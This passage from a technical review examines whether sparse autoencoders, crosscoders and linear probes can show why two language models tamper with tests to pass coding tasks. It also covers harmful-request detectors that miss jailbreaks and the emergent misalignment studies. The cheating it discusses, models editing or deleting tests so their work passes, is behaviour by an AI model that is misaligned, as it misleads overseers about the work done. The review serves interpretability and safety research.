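The usual labels can hide real differences. In the runs without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent reached 0.525 (the paper prints 52.5), similar to the runs with it. At that value, a latent's decoder vector is only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues' cutoffs would class this latent as shared, even though steering with latents like it changes the model's behavior. Looking only for exclusive latents would have missed it, but ranking the latents and steering with the most extreme ones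 found it.

### What "no difference found" shows about the two cheaters

Suppose the two cheating models share a base model, and the researcher compares them with a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. Several shared latents are active before each model tampers with tests, and no exclusive latent seems relevant. The researcher wants to conclude that the models cheat for the same reason.

The ten organisms give a rough idea of how much this result should count. Suppose the researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the models cheat for different reasons. If the crosscoder misses such a difference 60% of the time, based on its four successes out of ten, and never reports a false one, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 38% ($0.3/0.8$). With designated shared latents and a miss rate of 40%, it falls to about 29%. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, but that is still compatible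 with a true miss rate of up to about 26%, which would leave a chance of about 21%.

These figures are probably optimistic. Kassem and colleagues compared model organisms with the models they came from and knew what each organism had learned, so they could recognize a relevant latent. But the researcher doesn't know what difference to look for. The found cheater may also differ from the trained one in many ways unrelated to cheating, and those differences would use up latents.

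A better estimate requires planting differences like the one in question. The researcher could fine-tune several pairs of models from the same base, training one model in each pair to tamper when a test determines its score and the other to tamper after repeated failures. Both should tamper about equally often, and their activations should change about as much as the trained cheater's. If the method finds the planted difference in nine pairs out of ten, finding nothing in the real comparison is informative, but if it finds the difference in only three, a null result is little evidence about why the models cheat.

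Even a sensitive method covers only the layer and text the researcher examined. If every test in the transcripts both determines the score and is one the model fails repeatedly, the two triggers always occur together, and no dictionary can separate them. The transcripts need to include scored tests that the model passes at once and unscored tests that it fails many times. The researcher should also compare each cheater with the base model, because comparing the cheaters directly cancels out whatever both learned. If a difference-trained SAE finds similar changes in both, that is positive evidence of a match, unlike an empty list of exclusive latents.

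For cheaters from different families, the researcher can't subtract activations and would probably use a partitioned crosscoder. It always produces exclusive latents, so "no difference found" means that steering with each of them didn't affect tampering. If each run has a 40% to 60% chance of finding the relevant latent, as with the narrower latents about China, five independent runs would all miss it 1% to 8% of the time. More runs reduce misses due to chance, but they don't help if the two models represent the difference in a way that the crosscoder can't learn.

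## Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Detecting a known concept is an easier test for a dictionary than finding an unknown difference between two models. Researchers use probes, simple classifiers trained on labeled examples, to compare how well the dictionary's latents and the raw activations detect the concept. Three large comparisons from 2025 found that probes on raw activations usually beat SAE latents. If the same holds for tampering with tests, a latent that matches between the two cheating models may capture only part of what each model represents about tampering.

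### Two kinds of probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A score above some threshold counts as a detection. Training sets the weights using labeled examples, such as steps in coding transcripts marked as tampering or honest. An SAE probe does the same with a small set $S$ of latents:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x) + b$$

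The set usually contains the $k$ latents whose average strength differs most between the two classes. With $k = 1$, the probe is a single latent, as when a researcher uses one "tampering with tests" latent.

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. But they may make the concept easier to learn. An activation has thousands of entries, so with only 20 labeled examples, many sets of weights separate the examples perfectly, and most rely on coincidences in those 20. If one latent already tracks the concept, an SAE probe has very few weights to learn, so wrong labels should affect it less. It should also lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data, because it can't combine thousands of small cues that happened to accompany the concept in training.

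### 113 tasks and four difficulties

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these expectations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which ranged from simple ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with public dictionaries for both. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. They compared these probes with five methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression (a standard linear probe), regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

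Anyone who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test result will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". It simulates a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best score on validation data, and then applies it to new test data. They compared the practitioner's test AUROC with and without SAE probes among the options.

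With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes were expected to help in harder conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When data was scarce or unbalanced, the practitioner often chose them because they scored best on the validation set.

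The fourth difficulty was a change in the data between training and testing. For eight tasks, the test examples were in another language, used altered names or were more extreme versions of the originals. Logistic regression generalized better than the SAE probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase, so the description was accurate only for English.

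An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology data set. It took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also took the maximum, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the raw-activation probes still used only the last token. When these probes also used the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to weight most, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

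The study doesn't cover every possible use of an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. If so, an SAE probe's loss to a probe on raw activations is weaker evidence against the dictionary than it first appears.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on one safety-relevant task, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. The out-of-distribution test used other data sets, new jailbreaks and new harmless requests.

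A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit the training data well. A probe with about 20 latents fit it and worked nearly perfectly on familiar prompts, but clearly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had instead predicted that a few good latents would generalize better than thousands of raw numbers.

One possible explanation was that the dictionaries had been trained on ordinary text and not on the model's own chat responses. Smith and colleagues trained new dictionaries on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

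They also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation. This removes the limit on the number of latents, so any remaining loss comes from what the dictionary leaves out. On familiar data, the AUROC was about 0.002 lower than for a probe on the activations themselves. On the new data, it was 0.048 lower for the original dictionary and 0.039 lower for the fine-tuned one. The dictionary had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly when the prompts changed.

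The team also found a flaw in the data by inspecting SAE latents. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the time being because of several negative results, their own and other groups', but kept SAEs as one tool among others. They were unsure what had gone wrong. The SAEs may have learned the relevant features badly, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. The second explanation could also apply to tampering with tests, which depends on what the user asked for, what the test checks and whether the edit is legitimate.

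### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect a concept and steer a model toward it. It used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from public descriptions of the sparse autoencoders' latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

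| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

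Choosing the latent with labeled examples raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The same dictionary often contained a better latent for the concept, so much of the SAEs' poor result came from misleading descriptions. A researcher who searches two dictionaries for descriptions that mention tampering could easily compare the wrong latents.

The detection scores may also overstate how well every method works. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so a classifier could raise its score by recognizing which model wrote the text. Word counts did almost as well as the best-chosen latents, which suggests that much of the task could be done without a model's activations.

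A direction that detects a concept very well can be nearly useless for steering a model to produce it. The linear probe was much better than an SAE latent at detection but worse at steering. The latents that detected best also steered no better than those chosen by their descriptions.

### Better ways to choose latents

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that earlier tests steered with the wrong latents. It distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. One input feature fired strongly on the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". An output feature promoted the word "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

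To find output features, Arad and colleagues list the tokens that a latent's decoder vector should promote, then activate the latent strongly on a neutral prompt and check whether any of those tokens becomes likely. High output scores were common in the last third of the model's layers and rare in the first half. Few latents scored highly as both input and output features, so the passages that activate a latent are weak evidence of whether it can steer the model.

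Arad and colleagues then reran *AxBench* on Gemma 2 9B, using only latents with high output scores. The steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, up from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. This is close to LoRA at layer 20 (0.602) and further behind at layer 31 (0.580), but only about half the score for prompting. Selecting latents explains only part of the gain, because the rerun scored 0.293 and 0.387 even without the filter. At layer 31, about three quarters of the increase occurred without it. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain this part of the increase.

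The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose latents had low output scores, while the other methods' averages include every concept. Someone who wants to steer toward any of several topics can pick the topics whose latents work, but the researcher with the two cheaters needs a latent for tampering and can't use one for a different concept instead.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They matched latents to these tags, kept the 50 best pairs for each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, steering came close to the published LoRA score, though not to prompting. It worked almost as well without the output-score filter, which suggests that an accurate label is often enough to find a latent with a causal effect. Because these were again the concepts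 that the dictionary captured best, the result shows that dictionaries contain many useful directions, but not that one exists for a given behavior.

### Attempts to close the gap in 2026

Several groups have changed how they train dictionaries, with mixed results for probing. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces dictionaries meant to keep the information that later classifiers need. On the 113 tasks, one such dictionary for Pythia-160M did no better than an ordinary one when probes used one, two or five latents. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a training method based on masking clearly improved probing on unfamiliar data, but probes on raw activations still did better.

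*Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a dictionary whose latents are more consistent across random seeds. It scored about as well as the best ordinary SAEs on the same probing tasks. Making latents more repeatable therefore did not make them noticeably more informative, so a researcher has to test repeatability and informativeness separately.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to linear probes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They point out that a model can represent a feature as a direction that no linear probe can read reliably, because other features overlap with it. They estimate that recovering a million features, of which 100 are active at a time, takes about 20,000 dimensions with a linear method but only about 920 with a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity. A typical model has about 4,000 dimensions. A linear probe can work well on the combinations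 of features in its training data and then fail on new ones.

SAEs are nonlinear, but they failed on new combinations as well. An SAE's encoder estimates all the strengths in one step, using weights it learned from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. On artificial data, the SAE's dictionary still failed with this procedure, but the true directions worked almost perfectly. So the main problem was that the learned decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions. This is also a problem for matching, which usually relies on those vectors.

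On real activations, the search procedure with a separately learned dictionary beat raw-activation probes on Pythia-70M. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat TopK autoencoders on all eight data sets. Sparse methods can therefore beat raw-activation probes, at least on a small model, but this result did not come from the dictionaries that researchers commonly use to compare models.

Linear probes have also become easier to use for rare behavior. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Positive examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real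 ones, but too many made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, and subtle misbehavior may need more examples. Labeling is less of a problem for the two cheating models, because a model can pass an impossible coding task only by cheating.

### Discovering a concept or detecting a known one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to tasks such as probing and steering, where the researcher names a concept in advance. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because an SAE's dictionary provides a long list of candidates and a linear probe doesn't.

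One of their examples is a study of how a Claude model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported the idea. The researchers did not have to guess beforehand that "rabbit" was the concept to test.

Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Once a latent suggests a concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. For instance, a latent that fires on only some headlines about protests can still suggest that such headlines attract more readers, and the researcher can check this by labeling all the headlines.

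Kantamneni and colleagues are more skeptical, but they found a case that supports this argument. In a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, one latent often disagreed with the labels. Three language models checked 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But logistic regression could also reveal the suspicious labels once the researchers knew to check where its predictions differed from the labels.

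Matching mechanisms between two models involves both discovering concepts and detecting known ones. When the researcher looks through the trained cheater's latents and notices one that fires before tampering, they are using the dictionary for discovery. When they then check whether the found cheater has the same feature, the concept is known, and the latent serves as a detector. Peng and colleagues' defense covers the discovery but not the comparison. If a matched latent doesn't fire in the found cheater, the researcher should use labeled examples to test for tampering before concluding that the feature is absent.

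### What losing to a probe means for a match

When a linear probe detects tampering better than a single latent does, the dictionary has either spread the information across many latents or lost some of it. Similarly, in a model of neutrino detector data, a linear probe predicted errors in estimating a neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation tests for this concept (*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, 2026).

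The researcher can use the reconstruction test from Smith and colleagues to tell whether information is scattered across latents or lost. Suppose a probe for tampering scores 0.98 on the raw activations and the matched latent scores 0.70. If a probe on the full reconstruction scores 0.97, the information is still there but scattered, and the researcher should compare groups of latents or subspaces. If that probe scores only 0.75, the dictionary has lost much of the information, and comparing its latents can't recover it. The test transcripts should include unfamiliar tasks, since the loss in Gemma appeared mainly on those.

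Lost information makes the comparison less sensitive. The two cheaters may differ in the part that both dictionaries omit, and they would then look more alike than they are. Scattered information can make a latent's description too broad. Suppose a matched latent fires on 30% of the tampering steps in each model, all of them deletions of tests. The description "tampering with tests" would be too broad, and the match would provide no evidence about the other 70%.

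Neither problem shows that a given match is false. The two models may well share a feature for deleting tests, even if neither dictionary has a good latent for tampering in general. The negative results are averages over many concepts, and for some concepts a single latent does nearly as well as a probe. If a latent scored 0.97 on tampering and the probe scored 0.98, the difference would be too small to matter for the match.

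### Why a good probe does not identify a mechanism

A probe can score highly by learning something that merely accompanies the concept. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes in several models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Their accuracy was above 98% on data similar to their training data, but between 0% and about 30% on harmful prompts from another collection, HarmBench, most of which they classified as harmless.

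Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content in prompts and keeping the rest of the wording, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

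This seems to contradict the AUROC of 0.999 at Google DeepMind, but the studies used different training data and measures. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences and trained their probe on harmless requests that contained harmful text, which made wording a poor guide. If unfamiliar data lower every score by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but accuracy at the old threshold can fall to zero. The training data probably matter most. For the two cheaters, the negative examples should include honest edits to test files. Otherwise, the probe may learn to detect any edit to a test file.

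A probe can detect the right concept even though its weights point in a different direction from the feature. Suppose tampering adds the vector $(1,0)$ to the trained cheater's activations, while file length, which is unrelated, adds varying amounts of $(1,1)$. The best probe has weights $(1,-1)$, which cancel out file length and leave only tampering. If tampering also adds $(1,0)$ in the found cheater, but file length adds varying amounts of $(1,-1)$, the best weights there are $(1,1)$. The two probes have a cosine similarity of 0, although both models represent tampering in the same direction.

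If file length is similar in both groups, the difference between the average activations for tampering and honest steps is a multiple of $(1,0)$ in both models, which avoids this problem. This may help explain why the difference of averages steered better than the linear probe on *AxBench*, although both detected concepts equally well. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly argue that an SAE's decoder vector is a better guide to a feature's direction than its encoder vector, because the encoder only has to detect the feature.

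If both cheaters have the same base model, the researcher can also train a probe on the trained cheater and apply it unchanged to the found one. If the probe separates tampering from honest test edits in the found cheater with an AUROC of, say, 0.95, the two models represent something about tampering in a similar way. This conclusion doesn't depend on any dictionary, but the result wouldn't show that the information helps cause the cheating. To test that, the researcher can steer both models with the difference of averages.

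## Random controls and what a good score proves

Comparing a dictionary with a linear probe shows how much information its latents miss, but not how much of the dictionary's own score comes from having learned the model's features. To check this, researchers run the same tests on random controls, in which they set part of the dictionary, or the whole language model, to random values. Suppose the "tampering with tests" latent comes from a dictionary that reconstructs activations well, and a language model has written a convincing description of it. The researcher would like to conclude that the cheater uses something like this latent when it cheats. Random controls help the researcher judge how far the good reconstruction and convincing description support that conclusion.

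### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February 2026. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each activation. The most common features were present in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. The dictionaries had the right number of latents and the right L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

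Three of the four architectures explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that when every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. So the features could be found, and the other dictionaries reconstructed the activations fairly well without finding most of them.

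They could do this because many different combinations of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions come close to the same activation. Two dictionaries can also explain about the same amount of variance but differ in how well they recover the features. On the earlier benchmark with 16,384 artificial features, a TopK dictionary explained 90% of the variance and a BatchTopK dictionary 89%, but the average best cosine with the true features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

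A feature as rare as tampering with tests hardly affects explained variance, just as it hardly affects average prediction loss. A dictionary could explain most of the variance by reconstructing a single direction if that direction dominates the activations, as in the models Delisle and Tan studied.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three controls that can learn only part of what a dictionary normally learns:

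- With a frozen decoder, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and training adjusts the encoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, chance determines what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and decoder vector.

On Gemma 2 2B, the controls came close to the trained dictionaries on three tests. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionaries. This score measures how accurately the latents' descriptions predict which passages activate them. The controls scored 0.69 on detecting a concept with a single latent, against 0.72 for the trained dictionaries, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. In causal editing, the researchers replace some of the latent strengths for a word such as "Paris" with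 those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

These figures don't all come from the same control, however. The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
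| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained dictionary on one-latent probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but not on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20. With only three seeds per dictionary, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

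The editing scores outside this layer are nearly uninformative. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen control on Llama explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing.

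### How random the controls are

Both frozen-decoder controls still train their encoders. Descriptions and probes depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so these controls can learn what those two tests measure. The frozen encoder is a better control for descriptions, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any decoder vector being able to reach a given feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$, if reaching it means matching it exactly. But a vector doesn't have to match a feature exactly to represent it. Let $s$ be a latent's starting direction and $v$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector

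$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,v$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this latent has learned a great deal.

Korznikov and colleagues found that raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, which they take as further evidence that the score is insensitive to what a dictionary learns. But a comparable decoder that could not move at all scored 0.56 on editing and explained 43% of the variance, compared with 69% at a minimum cosine of 0.95. Letting the decoder turn even up to 18 degrees from a random start therefore makes a large difference, so the soft-frozen scores probably depend heavily on learning.

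Agreement between seeds also suggests that ordinary dictionaries learn more than a soft-frozen one can. If two soft-frozen latents from different random starts both learn the feature $v$ as far as the constraint allows, the cosine between them is about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, far below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Yet in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, an average latent had a match above that threshold in about 75% of other runs.

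The same arithmetic helps explain why a shared seed can cause false matches. Korznikov and colleagues found that one dictionary had reached most of its final explained variance after 5% of training, while most decoder vectors had barely moved. If two latents each keep a cosine of 0.84 with the same starting vector, their cosine with each other is about 0.7, even if they have learned unrelated things.

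### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage had activated the latent.

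The scores of the trained and random models overlapped for Pythia-6.9B but were further apart in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual input vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance. Good descriptions therefore required a consistent input vector for each token, but not a trained model.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse before a model processes it, since only one of many thousands of tokens occurs at each position. If the input is $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero, a random layer with weights $W$ turns it into

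$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

When a random network transforms sparse inputs, the same few coefficients stay active along new directions, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial networks that random networks can preserve sparsity in this way and may also increase it, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while latents from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, which would explain the similar scores. Bricken and colleagues had tried a model with random weights in 2023 and found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and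 "nature", but could not make much sense of the others.

A dictionary of word detectors can therefore get a high average description score. Heap and colleagues conclude only that these scores can't show that the latents of trained models are meaningful, not that the latents are meaningless.

### What near-equal scores show

If a trained dictionary and a random control get the same score on a test, the score isn't evidence either way about whether the dictionary found the model's features, because the test may be unable to detect the difference. The February version of *Sanity Checks* ended its summary by saying that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The version presented at ICML 2026 instead draws the weaker conclusion that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

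More demanding tests do separate trained models from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study of dictionaries for a model trained on chess games. The researchers used latents to work out which pieces stood where. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, dictionaries trained on a random model scored 0.01, and linear probes scored 0.98. Random token statistics help little here because the position depends on all the previous moves. The survey also reports that dictionaries with frozen random directions are worse than trained ones at reproducing a specific change in behavior when researchers can edit only a few latents.

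*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply to the frozen controls. It audits the same kinds of tests and treats the two studies as complementary. Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged dictionary. For one-latent probing, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise. For descriptions, the minimum was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 may be real, though small.

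Chanin also tested the metrics on artificial data, where the quality of each dictionary is known. Probes with 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for almost every trained dictionary, even though the dictionaries' average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another standard test, which removes a misleading cue from a classifier, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. It is therefore unsurprising that trained and frozen dictionaries get similar scores on tests like these. The most reliable metric in the audit was probing with one or five latents on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. It would test the frozen controls more fairly than the five data sets used so far.

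Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen controls on Gemma scored about as close to trained TopK dictionaries as to other trained types. They suggest that TopK's advantage on artificial data was an artifact of that setting. The advantage could equally be real but undetected by these metrics.

Good probing scores don't require training a dictionary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that a dictionary read directly from a model's output weights kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. That dictionary isn't random, since the weights come from the model's training, but its scores show that little of this accuracy depends on learning to reconstruct activations.

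### When two latents share only a surface trigger

Suppose the dictionaries for the two cheaters each contain a latent described as "tampering with tests". In the trained cheater, the latent tracks the model's plan to change a test so that it passes. In the found cheater, it fires on the word "assert", which most Python tests contain. If nearly every tampering step in the transcripts includes this word, both latents fire on the same steps and receive the same description. A copy of the found cheater with random weights could yield an equally good "assert" latent, so the match may show only that both models were given the same text.

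Word detectors are common among unstable latents, but a detector for a frequent word can also recur in every run, so a latent that reappears when the dictionary is retrained may still be a word detector.

The chess study shows how to test for such triggers. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, latents scored 0.52 on reconstructing it because many pieces were on their starting squares. When the researchers left those pieces out, the score fell to 0.01. For the cheating models, a researcher can collect honest edits that contain "assert" and tampering steps that don't, such as a command that deletes a test folder. If the latent fires on the honest edits but not on the tampering, its description is wrong.

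### Which control a match should beat

To test whether a match depends on anything the models learned, the researcher can randomize all the found cheater's weights except the input vectors for tokens. They then train a dictionary on this random copy, using the same settings and text, and search it for the best counterpart to the trained cheater's latent. They have to compare latents by activation strength, because the random copy's later layers don't share axes with either cheater.

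Suppose the two cheaters' latents have a correlation of 0.9. If the random copy also contains a latent with a correlation of 0.88, the text alone can explain the match. If its best latent reaches only 0.4, the match depends on something the found cheater learned in training. That could still be general knowledge of what tests look like, so the researcher should also try a related model that doesn't cheat. If that model also has a latent with a correlation of 0.9, the latent isn't specific to models that cheat.

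Searching a large dictionary also produces matches by luck. If a researcher compares average strengths over 50 transcripts and searches 16,000 unrelated latents, the best correlation will typically be about 0.5, assuming roughly normal strengths. Repeating the search after shuffling the order of one model's transcripts shows how high the best correlation gets by chance in the actual data.

A claim that the matched latent drives the cheating needs a control for steering, since random directions can affect a model too. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted 328 latents with a sizable estimated effect on a model's output, and still counted 225 after replacing the decoder vectors with random ones. A fair control changes only the direction. If $f_i$ is the strength of the matched latent $i$ on a token, and $j$ is a randomly chosen latent from the same dictionary,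 the control adds

$$\alpha\, f_i\,\|d_i\|\,\frac{d_j}{\|d_j\|}$$

to the activation, where $\alpha$ sets the overall dose. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses 20 such latents for each one it tests. An entirely random vector would be a worse control, because it mostly points away from the region where real activations lie and may disrupt the model for that reason alone.

If subtracting the matched latent cuts tampering from 90% to 40% in both cheaters, while subtracting any of the 20 control latents leaves it between 80% and 95%, the effect depends on the matched latent's direction. The subtraction could still be reducing tampering by making the models worse at editing files in general, so the researcher should also check that honest edits still work.

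Crosscoders don't yet have an established random control, and Korznikov and colleagues leave its design open. One option is to train a crosscoder on the trained cheater and the random copy of the found cheater. Both models' activations contain information about the current token, so latents for individual words could have substantial decoder vectors in both models and count as shared. If this control crosscoder also has a "tampering with tests" latent with a relative decoder norm near 0.5, finding a latent with that label in the real comparison is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

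## Dictionary comparisons checked by independent tests

Several research groups have used a dictionary to compare models and then checked the result without it, for example against the models' behavior or a direction computed without any latents. These checks are the best evidence that dictionary comparisons can find something real. None of them covers all five premises or compares a model trained to cheat with one that cheats on its own.

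### One dictionary for a model and its fine-tuned versions

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior becomes malicious on unrelated prompts. For instance, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports this effect after fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, then looks for what the resulting models have in common.

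They trained a single SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and kept it fixed. They ran activations from before and after each fine-tuning through it, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and computed the change in each latent's average strength:

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i(x^{\text{after}})} - \overline{f_i(x^{\text{before}})}$$

They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most, and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving the model coherent. The strongest of these is the toxic persona latent. In the base model's training text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

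Using a fixed dictionary for both models avoids the seed problem because there are no separately trained latents to match. Each latent uses the same encoder vector for both models, so a change in its strength must come from the activations rather than from different random starting weights. With TopK, a latent can also switch on or off because other latents changed, since only the 64 strongest stay active. A different seed might have produced a different list of latents, but that wouldn't make the change measured in this latent false.

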